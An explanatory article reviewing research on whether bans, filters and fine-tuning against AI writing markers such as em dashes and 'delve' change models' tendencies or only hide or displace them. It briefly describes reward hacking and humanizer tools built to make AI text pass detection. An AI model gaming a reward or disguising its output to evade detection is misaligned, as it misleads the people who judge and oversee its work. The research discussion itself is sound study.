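# Whether style rules for AI writing change a model's tendencies or only hide them

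## The claim that style rules hide habits, and how to test it

AI chatbots write in a recognisable style, and many people and companies now try to get rid of it. They tell the model to avoid certain words, punctuation marks and sentence patterns, filter them out of its output, or train it not to use them. These methods, called style-policing here, target surface markers, which are countable features of a text that readers associate with AI. *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, from the Reuters Institute, lists "delve", "intricate", "underscore" and "commendable" among the hallmarks of ChatGPT's prose. The em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence, is at least as notorious.

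A user adds a line to a chatbot's instructions banning em dashes and the word "delve". The next answer contains neither and looks less like AI writing. The model may now write differently in general, or the dashes may return as soon as the user deletes the line. The model may also have replaced the dashes with colons and "delve into" with "dig into", in which case a reader with a slightly longer list of complaints would notice no improvement. The answer fits all three explanations equally well, so reading it more closely will not show which is right.

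### How a model produces text, and where a rule can act

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and punctuation marks are usually tokens too. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request and the answer so far. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of p(next token | all tokens so far) over every step. A habit of using em dashes is therefore a raised probability of the em dash at many points in many texts. More broadly, a tendency is what a model is disposed to do across many prompts, including prompts and wordings that no rule mentions.

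The probabilities come from training, which happens in stages. Developers first train a base model to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and this model does little except continue documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Part of post-training is fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Another part uses rewards. Freeburg (2026) describes the usual procedure in *The Last Fingerprint*. People rate the model's answers, developers use the ratings to train a second model, called the reward model, to score answers, and those scores steer further training. If the raters like tidy, articulate-looking prose, the reward model will score it higher and the assistant will drift towards it. At worst, this leads to reward hacking, where the score rises while the quality developers wanted to measure stays the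 same or gets worse.

Much of the recognisable style seems to enter during post-training. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings to continue. The detector Pangram, which estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. Some of that gap may reflect which kinds of AI text Pangram was trained on. But Anand and colleagues also measured, without a detector, how much each continuation overlapped word for word with a large collection of text from before 2023. This gave the same order, with human text overlapping most, then base models' text, then post-trained models' text.

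A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that many models write before the answer. Models generate this text token by token, just as they generate the answer, so a style rule can affect it too. This matters to anyone who reads the chain of thought to find out what a model is doing.

A style rule can act through an instruction, an output filter, or training. An instruction in the system prompt or the user's message adds tokens to the context, which shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow but doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training). An output filter also leaves the weights unchanged. It either blocks a token before the software can select it or rewrites the finished text. Training changes the weights, either by fine-tuning the model on text that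 lacks the marker or by lowering the reward whenever the marker appears.

Suppose that at one point in a sentence a model gives the comma a probability of 0.35, the em dash 0.30, the full stop 0.20, the colon 0.10 and everything else 0.05. A filter that forbids the dash sets its probability to zero and divides the others by 0.70, which raises the comma to 0.50, the full stop to about 0.29 and the colon to about 0.14. The sentence still breaks at the same point with a different mark, and the odds between the comma, full stop and colon are unchanged.

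### Wikipedia's list and its stated purpose

Anyone who wants to write such a rule can start from Wikipedia's "Signs of AI writing", an advice page from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteer editors who look for AI text in the encyclopedia. The page lists patterns with real examples, including inflated claims of significance, vague attributions to "experts", constructions like "not only X but Y", too much boldface, and overused words such as "pivotal" and "tapestry".

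Wikipedia's editors intended *Signs of AI writing* as a field guide for spotting undisclosed AI text on the site, and they call it "descriptive, not prescriptive". In an older wording, which survives in FlowingData's *signs of ai writing on wikipedia* (2025), the list "is not a ban on certain words, phrases, or punctuation". The editors describe the patterns as potential signs of a problem and "not the problem itself". Boldface and broken markup are easy to fix, but they can point to less visible faults that break Wikipedia's policies more seriously. The editors therefore ask people not to treat the signs as the things to fix, since "that could just make detection harder". In an earlier version of the page, they added that polished AI text may have lost its surface defects and kept the deeper ones.

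Models lean toward statistically common phrasing, so in one of their examples, "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry". If an editor deletes the second phrase, the sign of AI writing is gone, but the detail about the train coupling is still missing and there is less to prompt anyone to look for it.

The list became a rulebook anyway in January 2026, when the entrepreneur Siqi Chen released Humanizer, a plugin that gives Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code 24 of the listed patterns to avoid. (A humanizer is a tool that rewrites AI text so that it passes for human writing.) Chen explained that with such a list, "you can just tell your LLM to… not do that" (Ars Technica, excerpted in beSpacific's *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells*). According to Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026),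 the volunteers' hard work "is now being weaponized".

### What "fewer markers" stands in for

A count of markers is a proxy objective, a measurable target that people pursue in place of the thing they want. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Em dashes were some evidence of who wrote a text while nobody was managing them. Once someone pushes the count down, the easiest way to comply is to swap the punctuation, and the count is then little evidence of anything else.

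People ban markers for different reasons, so the marker count is a proxy for different goals. Some want better prose. Deleting "pivotal" helps a little, but it doesn't add the missing fact about train couplings. Others are tired of sameness, which a shared blacklist could make worse if thousands of users push their chatbots toward the same remaining phrases. A third group wants to avoid being suspected of using AI. For them, a low count comes closest to being the goal itself, at least with readers who judge by the list. Others want better behaviour, such as less flattery, but a model that is forbidden to write "Great question!" may still agree with users who are wrong.

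Even avoiding suspicion is complicated, because readers disagree about what sounds like AI. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) compared 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had placed on suspected AI text with survey answers from 74 high school students and undergraduates in Vermont. The students complained of neutral, unemotional writing that didn't commit to an opinion, while the editors complained of enthusiasm and promotional tone. Some students took mistakes as a sign of AI, and others were suspicious when there were none. Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that readers often react to a mismatch between a text and its setting. A rule against promotional language could therefore satisfy a Wikipedia editor but make a chatbot sound more artificial to a student.

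The study does not establish whether these identifications were correct, and three editors placed about 70% of the tags, so it is better evidence of what people look for than of what models do. It also describes a loop in which editors add the features they notice to Wikipedia's page, and other editors then cite the page when they tag something. To some extent, a low score on the list means only that a text avoids what this community has learned to notice.

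### Hidden, displaced or changed

When a marker disappears from a model's writing, the underlying tendency may be hidden, displaced or changed. It is hidden if the model still has it but something keeps it from showing. It is displaced if another marker now serves the same purpose, as when the model uses a colon for the dramatic pause it used to create with a dash. It has changed if the model no longer has the tendency, even on prompts and in wordings that the rule never covered.

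A single rule might weaken a habit, push part of it into other phrases and hide the rest. Whether displacement counts as failure depends on the goal. A user who simply dislikes the look of the em dash should be happy with a comma. Wikipedia's editors describe what may be displacement on a large scale. They write that the newest models avoid em dashes so thoroughly that heavy use of commas and full stops has become a sign of AI writing, though that statement is still tagged "citation needed".

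Instructions and filters can't change a model's tendencies in the strict sense, because they leave its weights the same. How far they affect the writing while in force is still an open question. A ban on "delve" might make the whole answer plainer, or it might only remove that word. With training, all three outcomes are possible, and they are hard to tell apart because there is no instruction to delete to see whether the old habits return.

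Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* how much suppression and removal can differ. They trained small models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several equivalent expansions, much like synonyms, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of the expansions, three out of six in one setting. The fine-tuning didn't penalise the other expansions. They were just absent from the data, as em dashes are from a training set that someone has cleaned of them.

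The models' use of the missing expansions soon fell from about half of all cases to almost none. Yet when the researchers put a missing expansion into the preceding text, the model's internal state stayed nearly the same as with a permitted one, and it still predicted what came next accurately. This similarity and accuracy disappeared only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning. The time to suppression grows with the inverse of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, while the time to internal forgetting grows with the inverse square. A rate ten times smaller therefore makes suppression about ten times slower and forgetting about a hundred times slower. Luo and colleagues attribute the forgetting to noise that accumulates over many updates and makes the weights drift. They found a similar gap between suppression and forgetting in a model they trained on two languages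 and then fine-tuned on one.

This undercuts the inference that a model with clean output has changed, but it does not prove that style training only hides habits. Recognising an expression is different from tending to use it, and a person can give up "delve" for good and still understand it.

### Five tests

The easiest way to test an instruction or a filter is to switch it off and run the same prompts again, preferably in a new conversation, since earlier text that followed the rule may keep the style going for a while. The habit will almost certainly return, because the weights never changed. If the rule was taught through training, the nearest equivalent is to use prompts unlike those in the training set, or to openly invite the marker and see whether its use jumps back to the old level.

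To test for displacement, the tester lists likely substitutes in advance (colons, brackets and spaced hyphens for the dash, "explore" and "unpack" for "delve") and counts them with and without the rule. Some increase is unavoidable, as the filter arithmetic above shows, because a sentence that loses a dash needs another mark or a new structure. If the same construction survives, such as a clause held back for effect at the end of every paragraph, that is stronger evidence of displacement. Freeburg ran a small check of this kind on Meta's Llama models, which produced no em dashes, and found no double hyphens or shorter dashes in their place.

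Word counts cannot assess every goal, so a further test measures behaviour that does not depend on wording, such as whether the model still endorses a user's false claim, invents sources, or gives ten stories the same plot. If the flattering phrases disappear but the model agrees with false claims as often as before, the rule has changed only the wording of the flattery.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine its activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. Anand and colleagues averaged the activations of a post-trained model, subtracted the average for its base model, and treated the difference as a direction associated with post-training. When they removed that component during generation, detectors flagged the text less often for most of the 11 models tested. Removing random directions did not have this effect. This links the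 direction to what the model writes, not only to what it can recognise. If a style rule removed a habit from the text while activity along such a direction stayed high, that would suggest the rule had only hidden the tendency. Low activity would be weaker evidence of change, because removing the direction barely affected the strongest detector's results for two of the models, and a single direction may not capture a style.

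The last test measures how quickly a little retraining brings the habit back. It comes from research on unlearning, the attempt to make a model lose particular knowledge. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), researchers erased concepts from a model and then fine-tuned it on paragraphs about those concepts. The paragraphs left out the answers to the test questions, so any accuracy that came back suggested that the erasure had "suppressed rather than removed" the information.

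How quickly a model relearns a habit means little without a comparison, because any capable model can pick up em dashes from a few examples. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) makes the right comparison, with a model that was never trained on the target material. For a style habit, this would be a similar model that never had the habit. If the treated model picks up the habit much faster than that model, the treatment probably left some of it in place.

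The choice of retraining text matters just as much. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model to suppress a secret it had memorised. Training on the secret brought it back in one to three steps, depending on which part of the network they had edited. The researchers write that "A secret that returns in one gradient step was not removed". But the suppression survived training on related text that did not contain the secret. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) accounts for this difference in its method, with one round of retraining on the data that originally taught the bad behaviour and another on harmless reasoning examples.

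If a model that has stopped using em dashes quickly starts again after retraining on text full of them, it may have learned the habit anew. New learning would be a much harder explanation to defend if the dashes returned after training on ordinary text with few of them, or if retraining on em dashes alone also brought back the word "delve".

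## Prompting experiments: telling a model not to use a marker

An instruction doesn't change a model's weights, so the old habit returns when the instruction is removed. Experiments can still show how well a model follows the rule and whether its writing also changes in ways the rule doesn't cover. They can also measure how much content is lost, since a model that avoids a word may leave out what it would have used the word to say.

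### Twelve models and the em dash

In March 2026, Freeburg asked twelve models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, about 240,000 words in all. The models wrote both without restrictions and with an instruction to use flowing prose without markdown, the notation that turns symbols such as # and * into headings, bullet points and bold text.

Markdown almost disappeared from every model's essays. The instruction didn't mention em dashes, and the change in their use varied by model. GPT-4.1 went from 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words to 9.10, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 9.09 to 0.19. Meta's two Llama models used none in either condition.

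An instruction that doesn't mention dashes might well leave them alone, so Freeburg ran four of the models again and added a third condition, which also said "Do not use em dashes". The rates per 1,000 words were:

| Instruction | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 | 11.51 |
| No markdown | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 | 8.20 |
| No markdown and no em dashes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.57 | 3.86 |

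Even when told not to use em dashes, GPT-4.1 used more of them than the average human writer in Freeburg's comparison sample. The sample's eight published essays averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so some people use far more than any of these models. The ban seems to work less well in longer texts. GPT-4.1 still used 6.97 per 1,000 words when it wrote 5,000-word essays on three topics under the ban.

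Claude's result is the most relevant to whether a rule can do more than delete what it lists. An instruction against markdown cut its dashes from 8.46 to 0.19 per 1,000 words, whereas a filter that stripped out headings and bullets would have left the dashes in place. Claude seems to have treated "flowing prose" as a description of a style, while GPT-4.1 behaved as if it had received a list of forbidden items. With ten essays per condition, small differences are unreliable (GPT-4.1's unrestricted rate differed by almost one dash per 1,000 words between the two runs), but Claude's drop is far too large to be noise.

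ChatGPT used to ignore instructions not to use em dashes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in a post reproduced by Digital Trends that if users ban em dashes in their custom instructions (standing requests saved in the settings), ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do". The company added that users had to ask explicitly, and heise online's *Sam Altman* pointed out that ChatGPT would still use the dashes by default. OpenAI had made the model better at following the instruction without removing its tendency to use em dashes. By March 2026 default use had also fallen, at least in GPT-5.4, which used few em dashes without any instruction, so user bans can't explain that drop.

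### Where the habit might come from

Freeburg thinks models use em dashes because they carry document structure over into prose. Much of the best-organised text on the web comes from sites that use markdown, such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, where hyphens and horizontal lines separate one unit from the next. On this account, a model trained on such text learns to mark boundaries everywhere. When a user asks for plain prose, the model drops headings and bullets but keeps the dash, because it is already legitimate punctuation. Post-training then raises or lowers the rate. Freeburg concedes that the em dash has no function in markdown itself, so the theory is about a general habit of marking breaks.

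In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke attributes the habit to old books in the training data. GPT-3.5 didn't have the habit, while GPT-4o used about ten times as many em dashes as GPT-3.5. Between the two releases, AI companies probably began scanning printed books for training data, including many from the period when dashes were most popular. But the historical rates Goedecke cites are too low to explain the habit on their own. Dashes peaked at about 0.35% of words in 1860 and have recently stayed between 0.25% and 0.275%. A model that matched the 1860 rate would produce 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words, a third of what GPT-4.1 produces.

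Something must have amplified the habit, most likely people's preferences. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, Altman told a podcast host that his team had added more em dashes because users liked them, and that "now I think we have too many". Goedecke also tested a narrower version of this idea, that the habit came from the English of the African workers OpenAI paid to rate answers. That is a common explanation for "delve", but it doesn't work for the dash, because dashes made up only 0.022% of words in a collection of Nigerian English. Goedecke also doubts that models use dashes to save tokens, because a comma is just as short.

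Freeburg's experiments are inconclusive. The markdown theory predicts that em dashes will survive a ban on markdown, but so does every other theory, because the ban didn't mention them. The more relevant test compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but it found only four dashes, all in the base model's 8,186 words and none in the post-trained model's 9,241. If both versions used dashes at the same rate, all four would appear in the base model's text by chance about one time in twenty. Dashes also tend to cluster in particular essays, which makes the result even weaker. The base model's rate of 0.49 per 1,000 words is near the bottom of the human range, so it hardly suggests an unusual tendency to use dashes.

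The large differences between companies are better evidence. Their models presumably learned from broadly similar web text, yet their rates range from zero to more than ten, which suggests that post-training largely sets the level. This fits the markdown theory, but also the other theories. Freeburg admits that the markdown theory is hard to falsify, because it explains a high rate as amplification in post-training and a low rate as suppression there.

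### What remains when the banned words go

Claude may have replaced its dashes with colons and semicolons, or it may have written simpler sentences. The experiment's biggest gap is that Freeburg didn't count substitutes, apart from the small check on Llama, so its results don't show whether models substituted other punctuation or changed their style more broadly.

*Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) describes a pilot of Lita, a Japanese-speaking companion chatbot, run with nine colleagues for about a month. Lita kept lapsing into poetic language. A one-line instruction not to write like a poem didn't stop this, so Ikeda and Ishikawa banned nine specific expressions. The ban covered Lita's messages but not the private notes in which the model recorded what it had noticed about itself.

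The banned expressions appeared in 17.4% of the notes and about 1% of the messages. Lita's messages also used words for sounds and other sensations, which the ban didn't list, about 5.4 times per 1,000 characters. That was roughly twice the rate in the human participants' messages. Ikeda and Ishikawa conclude that "satisfying a lexical blocklist is not the same as changing register".

The notes complicate this conclusion, because they contained 10.6 sensory words per 1,000 characters, about twice as many as the messages. If the ban had removed only the listed expressions, the messages might have stayed closer to that level. But notes and chat messages are different kinds of writing, and the instructions for the messages also asked for a casual, childlike character, so the ban may not explain the difference. The ban was less effective on punctuation than on vocabulary, since ellipses were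 also banned but still appeared in 13% of Lita's replies.

Ikeda and Ishikawa also withdrew one of their findings. Almost every note opened with one of two stock phrases, and they first took this for a deep habit of the model. They then found both phrases among the examples in their own prompt.

### Why naming a forbidden word can backfire

Telling a language model not to use a word can make it more likely to use that word, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. A ban usually has to contain the word it forbids, and words in a model's context often become more likely in its answers. When a developer puts the ban in a system prompt, as OpenAI did with goblins in its coding tool Codex, the word is in the context of every answer.

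Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) called this the pink elephant problem in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*. One of their examples is a chatbot for applicants to British universities that must not discuss American ones. They gave models conversations that led towards a forbidden topic and measured how often the next reply mentioned it. Without an instruction, every model did so about a third of the time. Telling models to avoid the topic backfired only with OpenHermes-7B, a small, weak model whose rate rose slightly, from 33% to 36%. The 13B version stayed at 34%, and GPT-4 fell from 33% to 13%.

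Castricato and colleagues then fine-tuned the OpenHermes models on pairs of replies, one that mentioned the forbidden topic and a revision that didn't, training them to prefer the revision. The rate at which the 13B model mentioned the topic fell to 15% when it was told not to, but was still 34% without the instruction. Training had made the model better at obeying a ban without changing its default behaviour, much as OpenAI later described for ChatGPT's em dashes.

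A more recent experiment looks at when bans fail. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with obvious one-word answers and forbade the answer, for example by asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The chance of a violation depended on P₀, the probability the model gave the word before the ban:

p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

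The function σ converts any number into a probability. The formula gives about a 5% chance that the model will use a banned word it would otherwise almost never have used, and about a 45% chance for one it would almost certainly have used. Bans are therefore least effective against the words a model is most likely to use, which are the ones people most want to ban.

The ban made the forbidden word more likely in 27% of the failures, but also in 13% of the successes. Rana found that in most failures, the ban lowered the word's probability, but not by enough. Where P₀ was at least 0.8, the ban cut the word's probability by 0.90 on average when the model obeyed and by only 0.19 when it didn't. One-word answers are an unusually hard test, though, because a model has few alternatives to a word like "Paris" but many ways to avoid a dash in an essay.

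Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a broader rebound. They told nine open models not to mention a word, inserted up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and then measured the word's probability. In most models, the word was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest insertions, though GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound. A word is often more likely shortly after it has appeared, whether or not it was negated, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ban.

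*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares how easily a concept can be recovered from a model's internal state under different prompts. Recovery was easiest when the prompt simply mentioned the concept, somewhat harder when the prompt said to suppress it, and much harder when the prompt never mentioned it. The instruction to suppress the concept therefore weakened it, but by less than naming it had strengthened it. This gives some support to Rana's suggestion that users describe what they want without naming what they don't.

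For ordinary word lists, however, naming the words usually helps. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play the Italian version of Taboo, in which a player describes a target word without using several related words. Google's small Gemma model produced a valid description for 34.0% of cards without the list of forbidden words and 91.2% with it. GPT-OSS-20B reached 97.4% when it could reason before answering and 72.2% when it couldn't. With reasoning, its only violations were other forms of the forbidden words, a small case of displacement, since the prompt had banned those forms too.

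### Long lists of rules

Most style guides for AI contain many rules, and models follow all of them at once much less often than they follow any one. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on up to twelve simultaneous rules, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs, and used a program to check every answer. On average, models followed a single rule 72% of the time, and each additional rule multiplied the per-rule success rate by 0.922. With eight rules, they followed each one about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, fell below a 50% chance of following every rule when given seven, and 12 of the 15 models did so with three or fewer.

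Avoiding "tapestry" is easier than writing an exact number of sentences, and Vasileva found that rules about words held up better than rules about structure. The numbers therefore overstate the difficulty of following a typical style list, but small failure rates still compound over many rules. If a model obeyed each of the Humanizer plugin's 24 patterns 97% of the time, and the failures were independent, it would obey all 24 in only 48% of its answers. Asking the model to plan its answer first didn't help, and letting it correct itself or try five times helped it follow only one or two more rules.

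### The cost of obeying

A model that obeys may also write a worse answer. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, gave seven models 40 requests for explanations, advice and analysis, and added bans on things like commas, bullet points or the word "the". GPT-4o compared each answer with an unrestricted one and rated the restricted answers 17% to 48% less comprehensive, depending on the model. Ten human evaluators found similar losses in the three models they assessed. In a smaller sample, the restricted answers kept only about half of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones.

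Commas are hard to do without, so some loss is understandable. The semicolon ban is more informative, because almost any text can do without semicolons and they are more like the em dash. Llama-3.1-8B still lost 26% and Qwen-2.5-7B lost 42%. Forbidding only the conversational opening ("Certainly!" or "Great question!") cut Qwen's average answer from 448 words to 113. The missing punctuation can't explain losses this large. The bans seem to have made the models give a different, much terser kind of answer.

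Two further results support this reading. The researchers could predict much of the variation in answer length from the model's internal state before it had written a word. And when they let the model write freely and then asked it to rewrite the answer without commas or "the", Llama kept 96% of the original length, up from 49% when it had to obey from the start. Qwen went from 13% to 59%. So the models could write fuller answers under the ban than they did when it came with the question. The ban hurt the base versions much less, and Qwen's even improved slightly, so Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that post-training ties helpfulness to a narrow set of templates. But the base models' answers were considerably worse to begin with, so they had less room to get worse.

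In these experiments, a style rule changed the whole answer while it was in force, mostly for the worse, rather than only hiding a marker. A user could easily miss the decline. When a judge scored Llama's restricted answers on their own, the average drop was only 3.5%, compared with 23% when the same judge saw both versions side by side.

It is much less certain whether newer and larger models suffer the same loss. Most of the seven were small open models, and the only closed one, GPT-4o-mini, lost 31%. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, studied required formats such as JSON and LaTeX rather than bans. Open models lost accuracy in mathematics, science and logic, mostly because of the request itself rather than the software that enforced the format. Three recent closed models lost almost nothing when the format was requested but not enforced, and some of their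 scores rose. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) disputes that such models are immune. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 percentage points on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and argues that easier tests had concealed the loss.

There is little evidence on how much style rules themselves degrade a model's answers. None of these experiments measured how banning em dashes or "delve" affects the completeness of a current frontier model's answers, and the largest losses occurred in small models under bans that few users would impose.

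## Filtering and fine-tuning experiments: removing phrases from the output or the model

A filter removes a phrase even when the model fails to follow an instruction to avoid it. Fine-tuning makes the phrase less likely even without an instruction or filter. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on lists of up to 8,000 words and phrases. The paper uses "slop", a common insult for low-quality AI text, to mean wording that a model repeats far more often than people do.

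### Finding the overused phrases

Paech and colleagues had each model respond to 2,000 creative writing prompts from Reddit, then divided the frequency of each word or phrase by its frequency in human writing:

ρ(p) = f_LLM(p) / f_human(p)

The human frequencies for single words came from wordfreq, a software library of word counts. For phrases of two or three words, they came from fiction on Reddit and old books from Project Gutenberg. The researchers dropped very common words first, so "voice barely above a whisper" counts as "voice barely whisper".

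Google's Gemma-3-12b used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do. The ratio was 2,882 for "shimmered" and 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs". These ratios are so large partly because people rarely use the same wording. For example, they almost never name a character Elara. But the raw counts can also be high. One version of Mistral Small produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times in its answers to 96 prompts.

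Most models share some of these habits. Of 67 models, 98.5% had "flickered" among their 120 most overused words, and 68.7% had "voice barely whisper" among their 40 most overused three-word phrases. Other habits vary from one family of models to another, so Paech and colleagues build a separate list for each model. The lists also apply only to fiction, and a list for business emails would need its own count.

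### Blocking a phrase as the model writes

The simplest filter blocks individual tokens, so it can block too much when a forbidden word consists of several. If a model builds "catatonic" from "cat" and "atonic", a filter that blocks the first token also blocks every other word that begins with that token. Candussio and colleagues found an extreme case in their Taboo experiments, where one card listed the Italian phrase "per la miseria" as forbidden. A filter that blocked every token sharing a beginning with any word in the phrase removed 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions.

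The Antislop sampler avoids this by letting the model finish the phrase first. After each new token, the software checks whether a listed phrase has appeared. If one has, it goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The new probability is

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (in practice, a complete ban). The second draw includes only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top candidate's, which keeps out nonsense. It also lets a listed word through when there is no sensible alternative.

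Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving and "tapestry" is on the list. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. A ban with a strength of 0.2 divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, leaving 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely, below the 10% threshold in this example, so the sampler picks "Tapestry" again and keeps it. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the listed phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when a prompt explicitly asked for them.

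Backtracking cut the rate of text generation by 69% with a list of 1,000 phrases and by 96% with 8,000, although few users would want a list that long. With large lists, the software may have to backtrack hundreds of times in a single answer. The number of backtracks is a fairly direct measure of a hidden tendency, because the software backtracks when the model produces a listed phrase and removes it so that the reader never sees it.

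### Where the probability goes

Imagine that a model is about to name a princess. It gives Elara a probability of 0.70, Nadia 0.12, Freya 0.10 and Isolde 0.08. If a filter bans Elara, the other three share all the probability, so each of their numbers is divided by 0.30:

| Name | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.70 | 0 |
| Nadia | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Freya | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Isolde | 0.08 | 0.27 |

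In 1,000 stories, the number of princesses called Nadia would rise from about 120 to about 400. The filter always displaces names this way, because it moves the probability to whatever the model already ranked next.

The ban would still be a modest improvement for a reader who was sick of Elara. Two stories chosen at random would share a princess's name about 34% of the time, down from about 52% before the ban. But Nadia might now be far more common than in human fiction, and someone would eventually ban that name too.

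The software that Paech and colleagues released can generate a second set of stories with the first list of phrases banned, count phrases again and ban any that have become overused. According to a comment in the settings file, extra rounds "catch slop that emerges after the initial set is banned". But in the settings they published for a 2,000-phrase list, the quota of new phrases for later rounds is zero. The suppression scores also count only phrases on the list, so a newly overused phrase wouldn't lower them.

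### What models write when a phrase is blocked

Candussio and colleagues looked more closely at what a model writes in place of blocked words. With one of their filters, which also backtracks, 96.4% of the small Gemma model's Taboo descriptions were valid. People then guessed the target word from 38% of the filtered descriptions and 23% of those from models that had only received an instruction. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a filter pushes the model towards precise paraphrases, whereas an instructed model becomes cautious and vague. Only eight people took part, with 80 cards between them, so the gap may be partly due to chance.

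If this explanation is right, a filter preserves the meaning better than an instruction does. That helps in Taboo, where players try to convey a meaning without using the banned words. But it is a problem for someone who bans flattering phrases to stop flattery, because the model can still flatter in other words.

AI agents are models that act by calling tools, such as a function that writes a file. When a call fails, the software around the model usually adds the call and the error message to the context so that the model can learn from them. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that this made six small models more likely to write the same call again, mainly because they could now copy its text. In 24 simulated office tasks, 31% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's failed actions exactly repeated a call that had already failed.

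Gumaan then blocked the model from writing any failed call a second time. Exact repeats fell to 8%, and the share of tasks that ended in a loop fell from 29% to 12%. But the model solved 42% of the tasks, the same as before, partly because such a small model has other problems, such as writing that it has cancelled a meeting without calling the function that cancels it.

In one task, the model had to save the result of converting 88 kilometres to miles. Without the block, it made the same failing call five times. With the block, it made the call once and then four more times with pieces of the error message attached as an extra argument. Gumaan writes that "nothing has been fixed", even though none of the four later calls was an exact repeat.

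It is unclear how typical this example is. Gumaan chose the task because it had the most repeats, and the overall figures suggest it is not typical. To catch disguised repeats, Gumaan also counted calls after putting their arguments in a standard order. That count fell to 8% as well, which Gumaan takes as evidence that the model was generally writing different calls. But reordering arguments doesn't remove an added one, so this check would have missed the near-copy in the example, and the true rate of near-copies could be well above 8%.

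Gumaan also replaced the failed call in the context, which had set off the repetition, with a short description of the failure. Exact repeats fell to 16% without any block, though the interval for that drop just included zero. Adding the block reduced them to 7%, and the block still intervened at roughly half as many points as before. Copying therefore seems to account for some of the repetition, and the rest comes from the task itself, which led the model to the wrong call in the first place.

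### Training the ban into the weights

Fine-tuning avoids the sampler's delays because nothing has to check the text as the model writes. The usual way to train against a habit is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected texts and needs no separate reward model. Paech and colleagues developed a narrower method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), that trains on only one token at a time.

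Each time the sampler backtracks, it records the text so far, the token that began the banned phrase, and the plausible alternatives at that point as training data. In one of the paper's examples, a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected token is "Elara", and the preferred ones are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". Training makes the preferred tokens more likely than the rejected one and is designed to leave everything else unchanged.

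More precisely, the training works on logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each token before converting them to probabilities. Let Δ be the logit of a preferred token minus the logit of the rejected one. The loss, which training tries to reduce, includes this term for each preferred token:

w × ln(1 + e^(m − Δ))

Here m is the lead that the preferred token should have over the rejected one. The weight w shrinks as Δ approaches m and is zero once Δ reaches it, so the preference term stops widening the gap. With the default m of 2, that happens when the preferred token is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the rejected one. A second term penalises changes to the logits of all tokens outside the comparison, and a third penalises changes to the logits of the preferred and rejected tokens if they move too far.

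When Paech and colleagues effectively switched off the first of these brakes, the model removed 98% of the listed phrases, but its writing score fell from 67.8 to 19.6 out of 100 and its stories broke down into single repeated words. When they strengthened the penalty on the preferred and rejected tokens, the writing was fine, but the model removed only 56% of the phrases.

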